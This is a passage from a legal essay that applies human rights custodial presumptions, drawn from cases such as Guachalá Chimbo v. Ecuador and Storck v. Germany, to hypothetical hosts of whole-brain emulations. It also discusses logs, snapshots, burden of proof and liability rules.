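The *Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death* (2016), a set of UN guidelines, explains how to investigate such deaths. It revises a 1991 UN manual, which contained the model autopsy that Salman's widow accused Turkey of ignoring. Under the protocol, the custodian must report any death in custody without delay to an authority independent of it. The investigation must be prompt, thorough, impartial and open to scrutiny, and the family should receive the relevant documents. The protocol also recognises a general presumption that the state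 is responsible for deaths in custody. It isn't a treaty, but judges can use it as a detailed standard for assessing what a state did.

### The patient who vanished in Quito

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had to decide in *Guachalá Chimbo et al. v. Ecuador* (2021) what a custodian owes when, unlike in Salman's case, there is no body.

Luis Eduardo Guachalá Chimbo, a 23-year-old bricklayer in Quito, had had epilepsy since childhood. His mother, Zoila Chimbo, washed clothes during the day and sold roses in the evening, and couldn't always afford his medicine. By January 2004 he was having a seizure every half hour. On 10 January she took him to the Julio Endara Hospital, a public psychiatric hospital where he had spent a month the year before.

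The mother signed a form that allowed the doctors to use any treatment they considered appropriate. Under the form, the hospital took precautions against escapes and accidents but "accepts no responsibility for the consequences" of any that happened. She later said that a nurse whose breath smelt of alcohol stuck a needle into her son's arm more than six times, and that the injection left him "as if he was dead".

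She never saw him again. When she visited two days later he was not in his room, and staff told her variously that he was sedated, at the barber's or in occupational therapy. On 14 January he fell in a bathroom and cut his head, and nobody stitched the wound until the next day. On the afternoon of 17 January a nurse left him in the television room for 15 or 20 minutes and returned to find him gone. The nurse searched the hospital and its grounds but forgot to tell the guards. The hospital said it telephoned the family that day, but the family said they received no call.

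The hospital concluded that he had run away. Another patient told his mother that he had died of a heart attack during mass.

### Who had to explain the disappearance

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights found no direct evidence of an escape, and nobody had seen Guachalá leave. One expert testified that his drugs were heavily sedating and would have limited his ability to move and make decisions, but another pointed out that he had been walking without difficulty the day before. The judges said they could not determine what had happened to him.

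The Court still held that Ecuador had not secured the missing man's rights to life and to physical and mental integrity. A state is the guarantor of the people in its custody, so it is presumed responsible for their injuries, and the Court applied the same principle to a person whose whereabouts are unknown. Ecuador had to give a satisfactory and convincing explanation of what had happened to him, which its investigation had failed to produce. Its obligation to explain continues for as long as his fate is uncertain.

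This use of the presumption is bolder than the one in *Salman*. The detainee there had a broken breastbone, which suggests a blow, whereas Guachalá was only missing from a television room, and psychiatric patients do sometimes walk out. The result is still easy to defend, because Ecuador was at fault either way. If Guachalá died in the hospital, somebody hid his death. If he wandered off, staff had lost a sedated man whose doctor had asked them the day before to watch him closely. The judges called this negligent "at the very least".

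The disclaimer his mother had signed did not help Ecuador. The Court cited it as a sign that the authorities regarded the search as the family's responsibility. It seems right that the disclaimer did not protect the state, because if a signed disclaimer could defeat the presumption, custodians would include one in every admission form.

The search and the investigation were also poor. Hospital staff and police told Chimbo to file a complaint herself, although the state should have started investigating without one. Police did not inspect the hospital until 16 February, a month after her son disappeared, and there was no record that they examined his room, his belongings or the television room. Nobody questioned the other patients. Chimbo's lawyers applied for habeas corpus, an order to bring a detained person before a judge. In July 2006 Ecuador's Constitutional Court ruled in her favour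 and told the authorities not to close their inquiries until they had resolved the case. A criminal court closed the investigation 13 days later, and it stayed closed for more than three years.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Ecuador to keep looking for him, to hold a public ceremony admitting responsibility, and to pay his mother and one of his sisters $7,000 each for psychological treatment, among other measures. Two of the six judges dissented in part, according to the court's press release, *Ecuador is responsible for the violation of the right to health* (2021).

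### Consent from the wrong person

The judges also held that Guachalá had never validly consented to his admission or treatment. Patients must give consent themselves, freely, before treatment and with enough information. A disability does not show that somebody is unable to decide, so staff should first have helped him to understand and choose. His mother said he agreed to go to the hospital while they were on their way there. The hospital recorded him as mute and uncooperative on arrival, sedated him at once, and never asked for his consent later.

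Ecuador argued that this was an emergency. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepts that doctors may act without consent when a patient cannot give it and the danger is too serious and immediate to wait. But this exception could not excuse the hospital, because its rules required only a relative's signature and it did not try to get the patient's own consent during the following week. His mother's consent would have been inadequate anyway, because nobody had explained the diagnosis, the treatment or its risks to her.

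This part of the judgment is in tension with the part about the disappearance. The Court said that hospitals should take measures to stop patients leaving suddenly without understanding the risks, but this patient had never agreed to be there. The two parts are consistent if the hospital's duty was to notice that he was leaving, talk to him and tell his family, and not simply to lock the door.

### When the harm might have come from somewhere else

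The presumption works best for injuries such as a broken bone, which has a fairly clear date and usually an obvious kind of cause. It helps much less when the family already knows how somebody died. Nobody doubted that Mark Keenan had hanged himself in an English prison, so his case depended on what the staff should have foreseen.

Disease is a harder case than either. A prisoner may carry an infection for years without symptoms, so a diagnosis in prison doesn't show that he caught it there, even if he looked healthy on arrival. *Machina v. Moldova* (2023), which a prisoner with hepatitis C brought to the European Court, is an example. A blood test on admission would usually show whether a prisoner was already infected, and the custodian is the one in a position to offer it.

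Even proof that the prisoner fell ill in custody may not be enough, as the South African case *Lee v. Minister for Correctional Services* (2012) shows. Dudley Lee was eventually acquitted, but he spent more than four years in Pollsmoor, an overcrowded prison near Cape Town, awaiting and standing trial. He developed tuberculosis there in 2003. The courts accepted that he had caught it in the prison and that the authorities had been negligent in controlling the disease.

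The Supreme Court of Appeal still ruled against Lee. Under the usual test, a claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's negligence. Lee did not know who had infected him, and even a well-run prison can't prevent every case of tuberculosis, so he could not show that proper precautions would have prevented his infection.

Applied strictly, this test can let a negligent prison escape every claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 prisoners a year catch tuberculosis and that proper precautions would have reduced the number to 60. The prison's negligence caused 40 infections, but each prisoner can show only a 40% chance that his was one of them. Civil courts require proof that the negligence more likely than not caused his infection, so all 100 would lose.

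The Constitutional Court ruled for Lee by five votes to four. The majority held that judges should apply the test flexibly and with common sense. In its view, it was enough that reasonable precautions would have reduced the risk of infection and that the authorities' failure to take them had probably made Lee ill. He did not have to prove exactly what would have happened in a properly run prison. The four dissenters also thought the ordinary test could be unjust to prisoners, but they wanted to change the law openly and send the case back to the trial court.

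Lee won without a presumption like the one in *Salman*. He had to prove that he fell ill in prison and that the authorities were negligent, and the court relaxed only the proof that their negligence caused his illness. But in the invented example, a court that followed this ruling and found for every prisoner would make the prison pay for 60 infections that it could not have prevented. The court could instead award each prisoner 40% of his loss. The prison would then pay for roughly the harm it did, but the 40 prisoners it injured would receive too little.

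## Applying the presumption to a host

Agit Salman's widow could rely on the presumption because he was healthy when the police arrested him, his body had new injuries when he died, and only the police knew what had happened in between. An emulation would find all three harder to establish.

Suppose one company scans a woman named Ines and a second company hosts the emulation, running it at 100 times normal speed. The emulation, who still goes by Ines, passes a set of tests on arrival. On day 90 she tells a friend that she can't remember the two years she spent teaching in Lisbon. The host's logs are missing 40 minutes from earlier that week, and the host says it doesn't know why. If Ines was running at the time, she lived through about 67 hours in those minutes (40 × 100 ÷ 60).

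### Her condition on arrival

A prison doctor can check a new prisoner for bruises. The nearest equivalent for an emulation is to compare it with the original person, which would also show whether a host was running it badly. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) call this a test of fidelity and would include planning, language and the recall of particular events in the person's life. The emulation should match the original, not simply score well, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too.

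Scientists haven't agreed on a standard set of tests, and Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set "necessary, but not sufficient". Tests of memory can only take a sample. If a bad scan destroyed 1% of Ines's memories, and the examiner asked about 100 memories at random, the chance of missing the damage altogether would be:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Ines might not notice either, since people rarely miss a memory until something reminds them of it. According to Linssen and Koene, software that overlooks synapses while reconstructing a scan could erase memories, and the result would resemble retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. A host could therefore blame almost any missing memory on the scan.

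That excuse is much weaker if Ines described her flat in Lisbon during the tests on arrival, because the scan must have captured that memory. It still has some force, because lasting memories seem to depend on the brain's continual production of proteins, and a model that left out part of this process might pass every test on the first day and lose memories later.

Time also makes the comparison less reliable. Ninety days at 100 times normal speed is almost 25 subjective years. Anyone would forget a good deal in that time, but probably not that they had once lived in Portugal. Linssen and Koene recommend testing straight after the upload, because losing a biological body may itself change someone's personality and goals, but a fast emulation's results would soon be out of date. Testing Ines once every subjective year would mean a test about every three and a half days of clock time. If she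 remembered Lisbon at the last test, her host would have to account for only the few days since then.

Somebody other than the host should do the testing. A host could record poor results on arrival to excuse later damage, and an emulation hoping for compensation could pretend to have forgotten something. If nobody tested Ines, a court should assume that she arrived in good condition, because the host could have arranged a test.

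### What counts as an injury

The presumption also needs an injury, and an emulation's injuries may look like things that happen to everybody.

| Harm | How it might come to light | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Lost memories | She can't answer questions she answered on arrival | Ordinary forgetting, or a faulty scan |
| Altered character | Friends or repeated tests notice a change | Age, grief or the experience of being emulated |
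| Unexplained gap | Her memory or the host's log skips some time | A pause for maintenance |
| Deletion | An instance stops answering her friends | She moved to another host, or asked to die |
| Deletion, then restoration from a snapshot | She doesn't remember recent conversations | Recovery from a failed disk |

Altered character is the hardest of these to prove. Someone who grows short-tempered over 25 years has probably just aged. But an edit can take effect instantly, so it is reasonable to make the host account for an abrupt change that nothing in the person's life explains.

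A gap may not be an injury. If the host paused Ines for those 40 minutes, she lost only 40 minutes of contact with the outside world. Chomanski suggests that monitoring energy use might expose secret emulation laboratories. Electricity records might also show whether Ines was paused, because running a brain model takes far more power than storing one. They would be less useful in a data centre where hundreds of emulations share the hardware.

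The presumption is simpler to apply to deletion. If outsiders can show that an instance was running on the host's machines and nobody can now find it, the host should have to explain what happened to it, as Ecuador had to for Luis Eduardo Guachalá Chimbo.

### Logs that only the host holds

Police officers who falsify a paper custody register may leave crossings-out or use the wrong ink, but a host can rewrite an ordinary log file without leaving a trace. A complete log therefore proves very little if the host was able to rewrite it. The 40-minute gap suggests that the host was either clumsy or honest, because a careful wrongdoer would have filled it with false entries showing nothing unusual.

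Programmers have a fairly cheap remedy, which is to make the log tamper-evident:

1. The host's software computes a short fingerprint from each log entry combined with the previous fingerprint.
2. Every minute, it sends the latest fingerprint to an independent body.
3. If the host later changes an old entry, every fingerprint after it changes too, and they no longer match the ones the independent body holds.

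The fingerprints reveal nothing about Ines's life. But at her speed, if they are a minute apart, the host can still rewrite up to 100 subjective minutes of the log. The method also can't stop a host from recording a false entry. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg suggested tamper-resistant hardware as a protection for emulations. Such hardware might help here if it wrote the log where the host's staff could not interfere.

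Snapshots are the other main source of evidence. An expert could compare one from just before the gap with one from just after, but 67 hours of ordinary life would also have changed her brain, so the expert might not be able to tell an edit from an experience. One way to check would be to restart the earlier snapshot, give it exactly the same inputs and see whether it ended in the same state as the later one. If it didn't, somebody had probably interfered.

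Rerunning the gap requires a full record of the inputs, which is probably missing along with the log. It would also put a conscious person through the same hours again. If somebody tormented Ines during that time, the rerun would repeat the torment to prove it. Like trial repairs, reruns should be limited to parts of the model too small to feel anything.

### What the missing log proves

A judge could try to decide Ines's case by inference alone. Suppose that before anyone checks the logs, the odds that the host is at fault are 1 to 4, or 20%. Suppose also that a log is five times likelier to be missing if the host is at fault. Multiplying the odds by five gives:

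(1 ÷ 4) × 5 = 5 ÷ 4, so the probability of fault is 5 ÷ (5 + 4) ≈ 56%

Among 1,000 complaints like hers, the host would be at fault in 200. Logs would be missing in half of those (100 cases) and in a tenth of the other 800 (80 cases). The host would therefore be at fault in 100 of the 180 cases with missing logs, which is again 56%.

In an ordinary civil case Ines would narrowly win on those figures, since she has to show only that fault is more likely than not. But both figures are invented, and nobody has enough experience with emulations to supply real ones. If the starting odds were 1 to 6, the probability of fault would be 45% and she would lose. Under the European Court of Human Rights' standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, even 56% would be far too low.

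Relying on inference alone also rewards the host for destroying evidence. If the log would prove that an engineer damaged the emulation's memory, deleting it cuts the probability of fault from nearly 100% to 56%.

Under the legal presumption, a host that stays silent loses. If innocent and guilty hosts can explain themselves as often as the innocent and guilty police officers in the earlier example, 98 of the 180 cases with missing logs remain unexplained, and the host is at fault in 90 of those 98 (92%).

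### What would rebut the presumption

The host might prove that the original scan was defective. Since a different company scanned Ines, this could clear the host of causing the damage, provided it had done what it could to find and repair the fault. A host that had scanned her itself would still be responsible, but for the scan rather than for its hosting. In either case, the defect would have to explain her actual injury. Evidence that the scan blurred her sense of smell would not explain her missing years, just as Salman's heart disease did not explain his broken breastbone.

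The host could also answer that an outsider attacked its platform. Linssen and Koene imagine a virus that gets into a host's platform and tortures an emulation until somebody pays a ransom, and they doubt that perfect security is achievable. The host should have to prove the attack, for example with records from its network provider, because any host could blame an unknown hacker. Proof of an attack would show that the host didn't injure Ines itself, but the court would still have to ask whether the host had taken reasonable precautions against intruders.

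The host might also say that Ines chose this. Perhaps something terrible happened in Lisbon and she asked the host to remove those years, together with her memory of asking. Her sincere denial would then not show that she never asked. Because this defence could easily be true but would be even easier to invent, the host should have to produce a record of her request that an independent person took before the edit. A judge could read the record privately at first, since showing it to Ines might undo what she had asked for.

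Finally, the host might produce complete, tamper-evident records showing that nobody edited, restored or neglected her. This is the only one of these defences that an honest host can prepare in advance for every emulation. Ines's host can't use this defence because it can't account for 40 minutes.

### When restoring a snapshot erases the witness

Suppose during those minutes an engineer tried an edit, Ines became psychotic, and the engineer panicked and restored a snapshot from earlier that evening. Ines would wake up well, with no memory of the 67 hours. If part of the snapshot was corrupt, she might also have lost her memories of Lisbon. The engineer would have removed the injury and the victim's memory of it in one step. The police in Adana could not erase Salman's injuries this way, and his body remained as evidence for pathologists to examine and dispute.

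Some traces would probably survive outside the host's control. Friends might remember conversations with Ines that she doesn't. If the independent body also received a running total of her subjective hours, the total would be up to 67 hours ahead of the clock inside the restored model. But other emulations on the same machines would be unreliable witnesses, because a host that wanted to hide something could restore them all to the same evening as Ines.

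A good host should restore an emulation after a disk failure, so restoration isn't suspicious in itself. The host should report each restoration to an outside party. If it deletes, without a good reason, the state that was replaced, a court should presume that the deleted state contained evidence of an injury.

### Who could complain for a deleted instance

Ines can bring her own complaint. If the host had deleted her and kept no snapshot, somebody else would have to bring it. Salman's widow complained for him, and Guachalá's mother for her son. An emulation might also have living relatives who could complain, or a biological original who survived the scan.

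Some emulations would have nobody to act for them. The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a similar problem in *Centre for Legal Resources on behalf of Valentin Câmpeanu v. Romania* (2014). Câmpeanu, a young orphan with HIV and a severe learning disability, died in a psychiatric hospital in 2004. He had no relatives or guardian, so the Court let a charity whose staff had seen him shortly before his death bring the case. Otherwise Romania could have escaped scrutiny because nobody had been looking after him. The Court treated the circumstances as exceptional, but a lack of independent friends might be quite common among emulations that have spent their whole existence with one host.

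Because an animal can't hire its own protectors, Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused animal emulations and keep part of the damages. The payment would encourage people to look for abuse, but it would also give them a financial interest in abuse occurring. A deleted human emulation can't hire protectors either, so the idea seems worth extending to human emulations.

A restored snapshot is a more awkward complainant. If Ines is the same person as the instance that the engineer wiped, she has lost 67 hours and can complain as the victim. If they are different people, the wiped instance is dead, and Ines can complain as a survivor closer to her than any sister. A court could accept the complaint on either view and postpone the question of identity until it had to decide how much compensation Ines should receive. But she can't complain about a wipe she doesn't know about,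 which is another reason for hosts to report every restoration.

### Accidents that speak for themselves

Similar rules exist outside human rights law. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel fell on a man walking past a flour dealer's shop. A witness saw it fall from the shop but didn't know how. The trial judge found no evidence of negligence, but the Court of Exchequer ruled for the injured man. Chief Baron Pollock said that in some cases *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), and lawyers still call the doctrine by that name.

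Lawyers have disagreed about whether the doctrine shifts the burden of proof. According to the headnote of *Byrne v. Boadle*, the accident was enough to make the dealer prove that he hadn't been negligent. On a narrower view, such an accident only allows a jury to infer negligence. *The Law of Falling Objects* (2007) cites a writer who observed in 1929 that some courts, "perhaps unguardedly", treated the doctrine as shifting the burden. On the narrower view, Ines's host could say nothing and hope that the jury didn't infer negligence.

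*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) comes closer to hers. Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed and woke up with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious, so he couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The California Supreme Court held that everyone who had controlled his body, or the things that might have injured it, had to give an initial explanation. An emulation could use the same rule if its host rented machines from a cloud provider and the two blamed each other.

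Res ipsa loquitur depends on common experience. Everyone knows that barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, and surgeons know that removing an appendix doesn't normally damage a shoulder, but nobody knows how often emulations lose memories when their hosts do everything right. The custodial presumption suits the first emulations better because it relies on the host's control and access to the evidence, not on how such accidents usually happen.

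### The European Union's rules on defective software

The most detailed private-law model is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It replaces a 1985 law on defective products and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It covers software, including software that people use through the cloud. A claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness but must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Several rules make this easier:

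- If a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product is defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- If the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court presumes the link between them.
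- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions, but it can't use a contract to exclude its liability or pay less because a third party contributed to the harm. The directive's preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in a defective product. It also says that a product breaks the safety rules if it lacks a legally required means of logging.

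All of this would help Ines, but it might not cover her missing 40 minutes. The host has to disclose only evidence at its disposal, which excludes a log that no longer exists. The logging rule might not apply either if the host had the required equipment but lost one recording. The custodial presumption is stricter because the host must explain the loss. This difference is deliberate, since the preamble says the rules on complex cases are meant to avoid "a reversal of the burden of proof".

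Ines may be unable to claim under the directive, because only natural persons (human beings, not companies) can do so. If a court regarded her as software, she would be the defective product, and the directive doesn't cover damage to the product itself. Her sister might try to claim for the destruction of data, but the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, which could rule out a claim for any emulation with a job. According to the preamble, someone who can restore data from a backup at no cost hasn't necessarily suffered a material loss. On that reasoning, a host that deleted Ines and restored her from a snapshot might owe nothing.

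A legislature could recognise emulations as persons and treat only the brain model and the host's other software as products. Judges would still struggle to decide what counts as a defect. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) reproduces a summary of an article in which the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc argues that products containing AI are hard to judge by the usual test because they have "behavior" and not just fixed conditions. If Ines became gloomy, the model might be faulty, or she might have good reason to be gloomy and the model might be reproducing her accurately.

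The time limits would also need changing. A claimant has three years from the day she learns, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. An emulation running at a hundredth of normal speed would experience those three years as about eleven days. The right to claim usually expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 if an injury was slow to emerge, so an emulation restarted from an old snapshot could already be too late to sue.

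### Whether honest hosts would become insurers

A host could fairly complain that the presumption makes it bear the risks of a technology nobody fully understands. A police officer who didn't hit a detainee can often find out how he was hurt, because people have long experience with physical injuries, but an honest host might investigate for a year and still not know why Ines forgot Lisbon.

The earlier figures are based on the assumption that innocent hosts could explain nine cases in ten. If they could explain only half, 130 of the 180 cases with missing logs would remain unexplained. The host would be innocent in 40 of those, or 31%, up from 8%. The presumption would be least accurate in the early years, when hosts understood their emulations least.

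Something like this happened to the defendants in *Ybarra*. When the case went back for trial, the doctors and nurses who testified said they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury, and the judge held them liable anyway.

Under European law, scientific uncertainty doesn't automatically excuse the defendant. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2015, the Court held that a pacemaker could count as defective because others in its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the pacemaker itself was faulty. In 2017, it allowed national courts to presume that a vaccine was defective and had caused an illness, even without a scientific consensus, if the evidence was serious, specific and consistent. By analogy, Ines's case would be stronger if other emulations running on the same software had also lost memories.

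But the new directive gives manufacturers a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. It lets governments keep existing laws that deny this defence, or remove it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. Emulation would be a good candidate for such an exception, because the defence would otherwise protect hosts most when emulations were in most danger.

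Politicians are still arguing about who should pay when AI causes harm. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want to revive a separate AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that Europe already has a full set of rules in its AI Act. Neither side was thinking of emulations. Their case differs in one respect, because an emulation like Ines can't live without a host, whereas the owner of a faulty charger can buy another brand.

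The best reason for putting the cost of an unexplained fault on hosts is that Ines has to live with the fault if her host doesn't pay to repair it, even though she had no control over the technology and earned nothing from it. Chomanski suggests that companies might sell liability insurance to people who build emulations, which would spread the cost. At first, though, insurers would have no record of past losses to base prices on, and high premiums might drive out careful small hosts.

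A fairer rule would separate blame from the cost of repair. If a host's complete, tamper-evident records show no edit, unreported restoration or neglect, a court should not find that the host wronged the emulation, even if nobody can explain the fault. All hosts could pay into a fund for repairing such faults. In *Product liability*, a consultation on the law in England and Wales that runs until 14 January 2027, the Law Commission provisionally proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. A shared fund would be one way to apply that mechanism to emulations.

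The fund would also be open to abuse, because a careless host might claim that every fault was unexplained and let its competitors pay. A host should therefore have to let outside engineers examine the fault before the fund pays anything. A host with 40 minutes missing from its logs should pay for the repair itself.

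## Binding private hosts and enforcing their duties

Human rights treaties bind only states, so Ines's host would owe her an explanation, or the cost of a repair, only if national law required it. Private clinics and prisons raise the same problem, and lawyers have found three ways to address it. The state may have to supervise the company, the state may be responsible for what the company does on its behalf, or the company may be liable under tort law to the person it holds.

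### A locked ward in Bremen

The duty to supervise comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Storck v. Germany* (2005). In July 1977, after serious family conflicts, Waltraud Storck's father had her placed in a private psychiatric clinic in Bremen when she was 18. The clinic kept her in a locked ward for about 20 months, although she had never signed a consent form and no judge had ordered her detention. She tried to escape several times, and in March 1979 the police brought her back by force without checking whether the clinic had any right to keep her.

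Storck later lost the ability to speak for more than eleven years. In 1994 a professor of child psychiatry concluded that she had never had schizophrenia and that her behaviour had come from conflicts with her family.

Germany denied responsibility for what a private clinic had done, pointing out that such clinics needed a licence, that unlawful detention carried up to ten years in prison and that victims could sue. The Court replied that punishment and damages come too late for someone in a locked ward on strong drugs, who can't get outside help while detained. It said such clinics need "not only a licence, but also competent supervision on a regular basis".

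Local law contained good safeguards, but only for patients whom a judge had ordered into hospital. The clinic never sought a judge's order, so it also avoided the inspectors. A law on emulations would repeat this mistake if it sent inspectors only to hosts that a court had already found to be detaining somebody.

The case also shows how slowly this method works. The Court ruled five years after Storck applied to it and 26 years after she left the locked ward. For an emulation running at 100 times normal speed, those five years would be 500 subjective years. Complaints to Strasbourg therefore couldn't rescue anybody, though they might push governments to pass laws on hosts.

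A German appeal court had earlier rejected Storck's claim for damages, partly because she had missed a three-year deadline. It reasoned that she had always known she was held against her will. The European Court of Human Rights objected that the German judges had ignored her condition during and after her detention, and that she had not seen her medical file until 1997, despite repeated requests. A host could make an emulation miss a similar deadline by pausing it or withholding its logs. The deadline for suing a host should therefore count only time when the emulation is running, can reach a lawyer and has its records.

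### A death in a clinic that worked for the state

In *Ximenes Lopes v. Brazil* (2006), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered a private psychiatric clinic that treated patients for Brazil's public health system. Damião Ximenes Lopes, aged 30, entered the clinic on 1 October 1999 in excellent physical condition. Two days later he became aggressive and refused to leave a bathroom. A nurse's aide and two other patients forced him out, injuring his face, and staff tied him up.

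The next morning his mother found him bleeding, bruised and dirty, with his hands tied behind him, shouting for the police. The clinic's director prescribed drugs without examining him and left. No doctor was there when he died about two hours later. The director came back, recorded a cardiorespiratory arrest and wrote that the body had no external injuries. An autopsy the same day, at an institute where the director also worked, found bruises and grazes but listed the cause of death as unknown.

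Brazil admitted responsibility for the death but denied that its courts and investigators had failed the family. According to Loyola Law School's *Ximenes Lopes v. Brazil*, the Court found against Brazil on the investigation too. Fifteen years later, Brazil had still not fully complied with the judgment.

According to the Court, when a state hires a clinic to provide a public service, the acts of the clinic's staff count as the state's own. When patients pay a clinic themselves, the state is liable only if it has failed to regulate and supervise the clinic. In both cases the state must arrange inspections of psychiatric institutions and deal with complaints.

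Most hosts would probably be like the clinic with paying patients. A state that had passed sensible laws and inspected a host properly would not be liable if an engineer there tormented an emulation. But if the state had paid the host to take in emulations from a bankrupt competitor, it would be liable for the engineer's acts however good its inspections were. That might make states reluctant to pay for such rescues, or careful about which hosts they hired.

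The director's two jobs are also a warning. If only a few dozen engineers understand emulations, whoever examines a damaged emulation may well have worked for its host or hope to work there. An inspectorate would need to train its own engineers before it had much work for them.

### Suing the host directly

Tort law binds private parties directly rather than through the state. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, publishes Restatements, which summarize the law of the American states. Courts don't have to follow them but often do.

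Section 314A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) sets out exceptions to the rule that a bystander has no duty to rescue a stranger. One exception covers anyone who takes custody of another person, voluntarily or because the law requires it, in circumstances that deprive that person of the normal opportunities for protection. The custodian must take reasonable steps to protect the person from an unreasonable risk of physical harm, and must give first aid and look after them until somebody else can. Section 40 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* (2012) has a similar rule, but makes the duty depend on whether the custodian has a superior ability to protect the other person.

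Both versions suit emulations. They apply to companies as well as governments, and to a custodian who voluntarily took somebody in, so a host couldn't escape the duty by saying it had seized nobody. A host is also far better able to protect an emulation than the emulation is, since an emulation can't back itself up.

The words "physical harm" are more of a problem. The Third Restatement defines physical harm as impairment of the human body or damage to land or tangible property. A host's lawyer would argue that an emulation has no human body and that its lost memories are missing data. A judge could answer that the same loss in a biological person would be a brain injury, but that would be a bold ruling for a trial judge to make alone. A legislature could settle the point with one sentence defining harm to an emulated mind as personal injury.

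Under tort law, the claimant must also prove carelessness, so the legislature would have to add the presumption of responsibility. Tort law mostly provides money after the harm is done, which the judges in Storck's case thought was too little protection for someone who can't call for help.

### A contractor that blamed the government

Hosts that work for a government might claim to share its legal protections. The US Supreme Court considered such an argument in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided on 25 February 2026.

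GEO runs a private immigration detention centre in Aurora, Colorado. According to FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch*, a former detainee challenged two of its policies. One required detainees to clean common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. The other paid them $1 a day for jobs such as cooking and laundry. The detainee claims that the first policy was forced labour and that GEO unjustly enriched itself through the second. The two classes in the case include about 60,000 detainees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*.

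GEO said it had only done what the immigration authorities told it to. It relied on a 1940 case, *Yearsley*, which protects contractors who carry out the government's lawful instructions. The trial judge disagreed, finding that GEO had devised the work rules itself and gone well beyond its contract. GEO wanted to appeal before the trial.

GEO could appeal before trial only if *Yearsley* gave it immunity from being tried, rather than just a defence against liability. A trial would destroy a right not to be tried, so a court must hear an appeal about immunity first. If a court wrongly rejects a defence, an appeal court can still correct the mistake after the trial. Mann explains in *Court rejects ICE contractor's right to immediate appeal* that Justice Kagan's opinion held that *Yearsley* offers only a defence, because it depends on the contractor having acted lawfully. Immunity belongs to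 the government, and a company can't acquire it through a contract. All nine justices agreed that GEO's appeal had to wait, and the United States government had taken the detainees' side.

The ruling is about timing and doesn't decide whether GEO broke the law. But timing could decide an emulation's case, because a host with immunity might never have to disclose its logs, and the emulation could prove very little without them. A host with only a defence has to produce evidence and argue that it acted lawfully.

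A host could impose an equivalent of GEO's cleaning policy by telling an emulation to work or spend three days alone. At 1,000 times normal speed, three days of clock time would be more than eight subjective years. Only a host with a government contract could use the *Yearsley* defence, and it would have to show that the government had lawfully authorised that specific threat.

### Whether a host should make a profit

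In 2004 the Israeli parliament authorised a single prison that a company would build and run. Israel's Supreme Court went much further than supervising private custodians and struck the law down by eight votes to one in *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009).

Most of them held that the transfer of power was itself the violation. They did not rely on the fear that a company would treat prisoners worse, because that was a prediction and they doubted that it was enough to overturn an act of parliament. Taking away somebody's liberty is justified only if it serves an essential public interest, so it matters whether the jailer is acting for the public or mainly for private gain. A company that runs a prison for profit also turns its inmates into a means of making money, which most of the judges considered an affront to the inmates' dignity.

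Justice Levy dissented. He thought the state had exchanged its direct powers for powers of supervision, and that the court should have let the prison open before deciding whether it violated anyone's rights. In *The Israeli Supreme Court Decision to Invalidate Prison Privatization*, Medina considers one reading of the judgment, that the culture of profit-making organisations creates the danger of abuse. Medina objects that, on this reading, the court assumed what private prisons would do without looking at any evidence.

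If the majority was right, a government shouldn't pay a commercial host to carry out an emulation's prison sentence. It is less clear that the ruling applies to ordinary hosting, because a host that runs a paying customer isn't punishing anybody and uses no public power. Private hospitals and care homes also profit from people who depend on them completely, and few people think this alone violates the patients' dignity.

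The argument about dignity is stronger if the emulation can't leave, or if the host sells the emulation's work and keeps the money, because the emulation is then a means of making profits. But a ban on commercial hosts would leave only governments and charities, which might have room for very few emulations, and would make it harder for an emulation to leave a bad host. It seems better to allow profit but forbid the arrangements that make it objectionable, such as keeping an emulation's wages or charging it to leave.

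### Terms of service that waive liability

A commercial host would surely ask its customers to sign away their right to sue. The disclaimer that Luis Eduardo Guachalá Chimbo's mother signed did not protect Ecuador, and private companies can't always rely on such forms either.

In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a form, signed by a patient on entering a university hospital, that released the hospital from liability for its staff's negligence. The court listed several features of an invalid waiver: the service is essential, the business has far more bargaining power than the customer, it offers standard terms with no option to pay more for protection against negligence, and the customer comes under its control. A hosting contract could easily have all of these features. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents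 businesses from excluding liability to consumers for death or personal injury caused by negligence, and it counts harm to a person's mental condition as personal injury.

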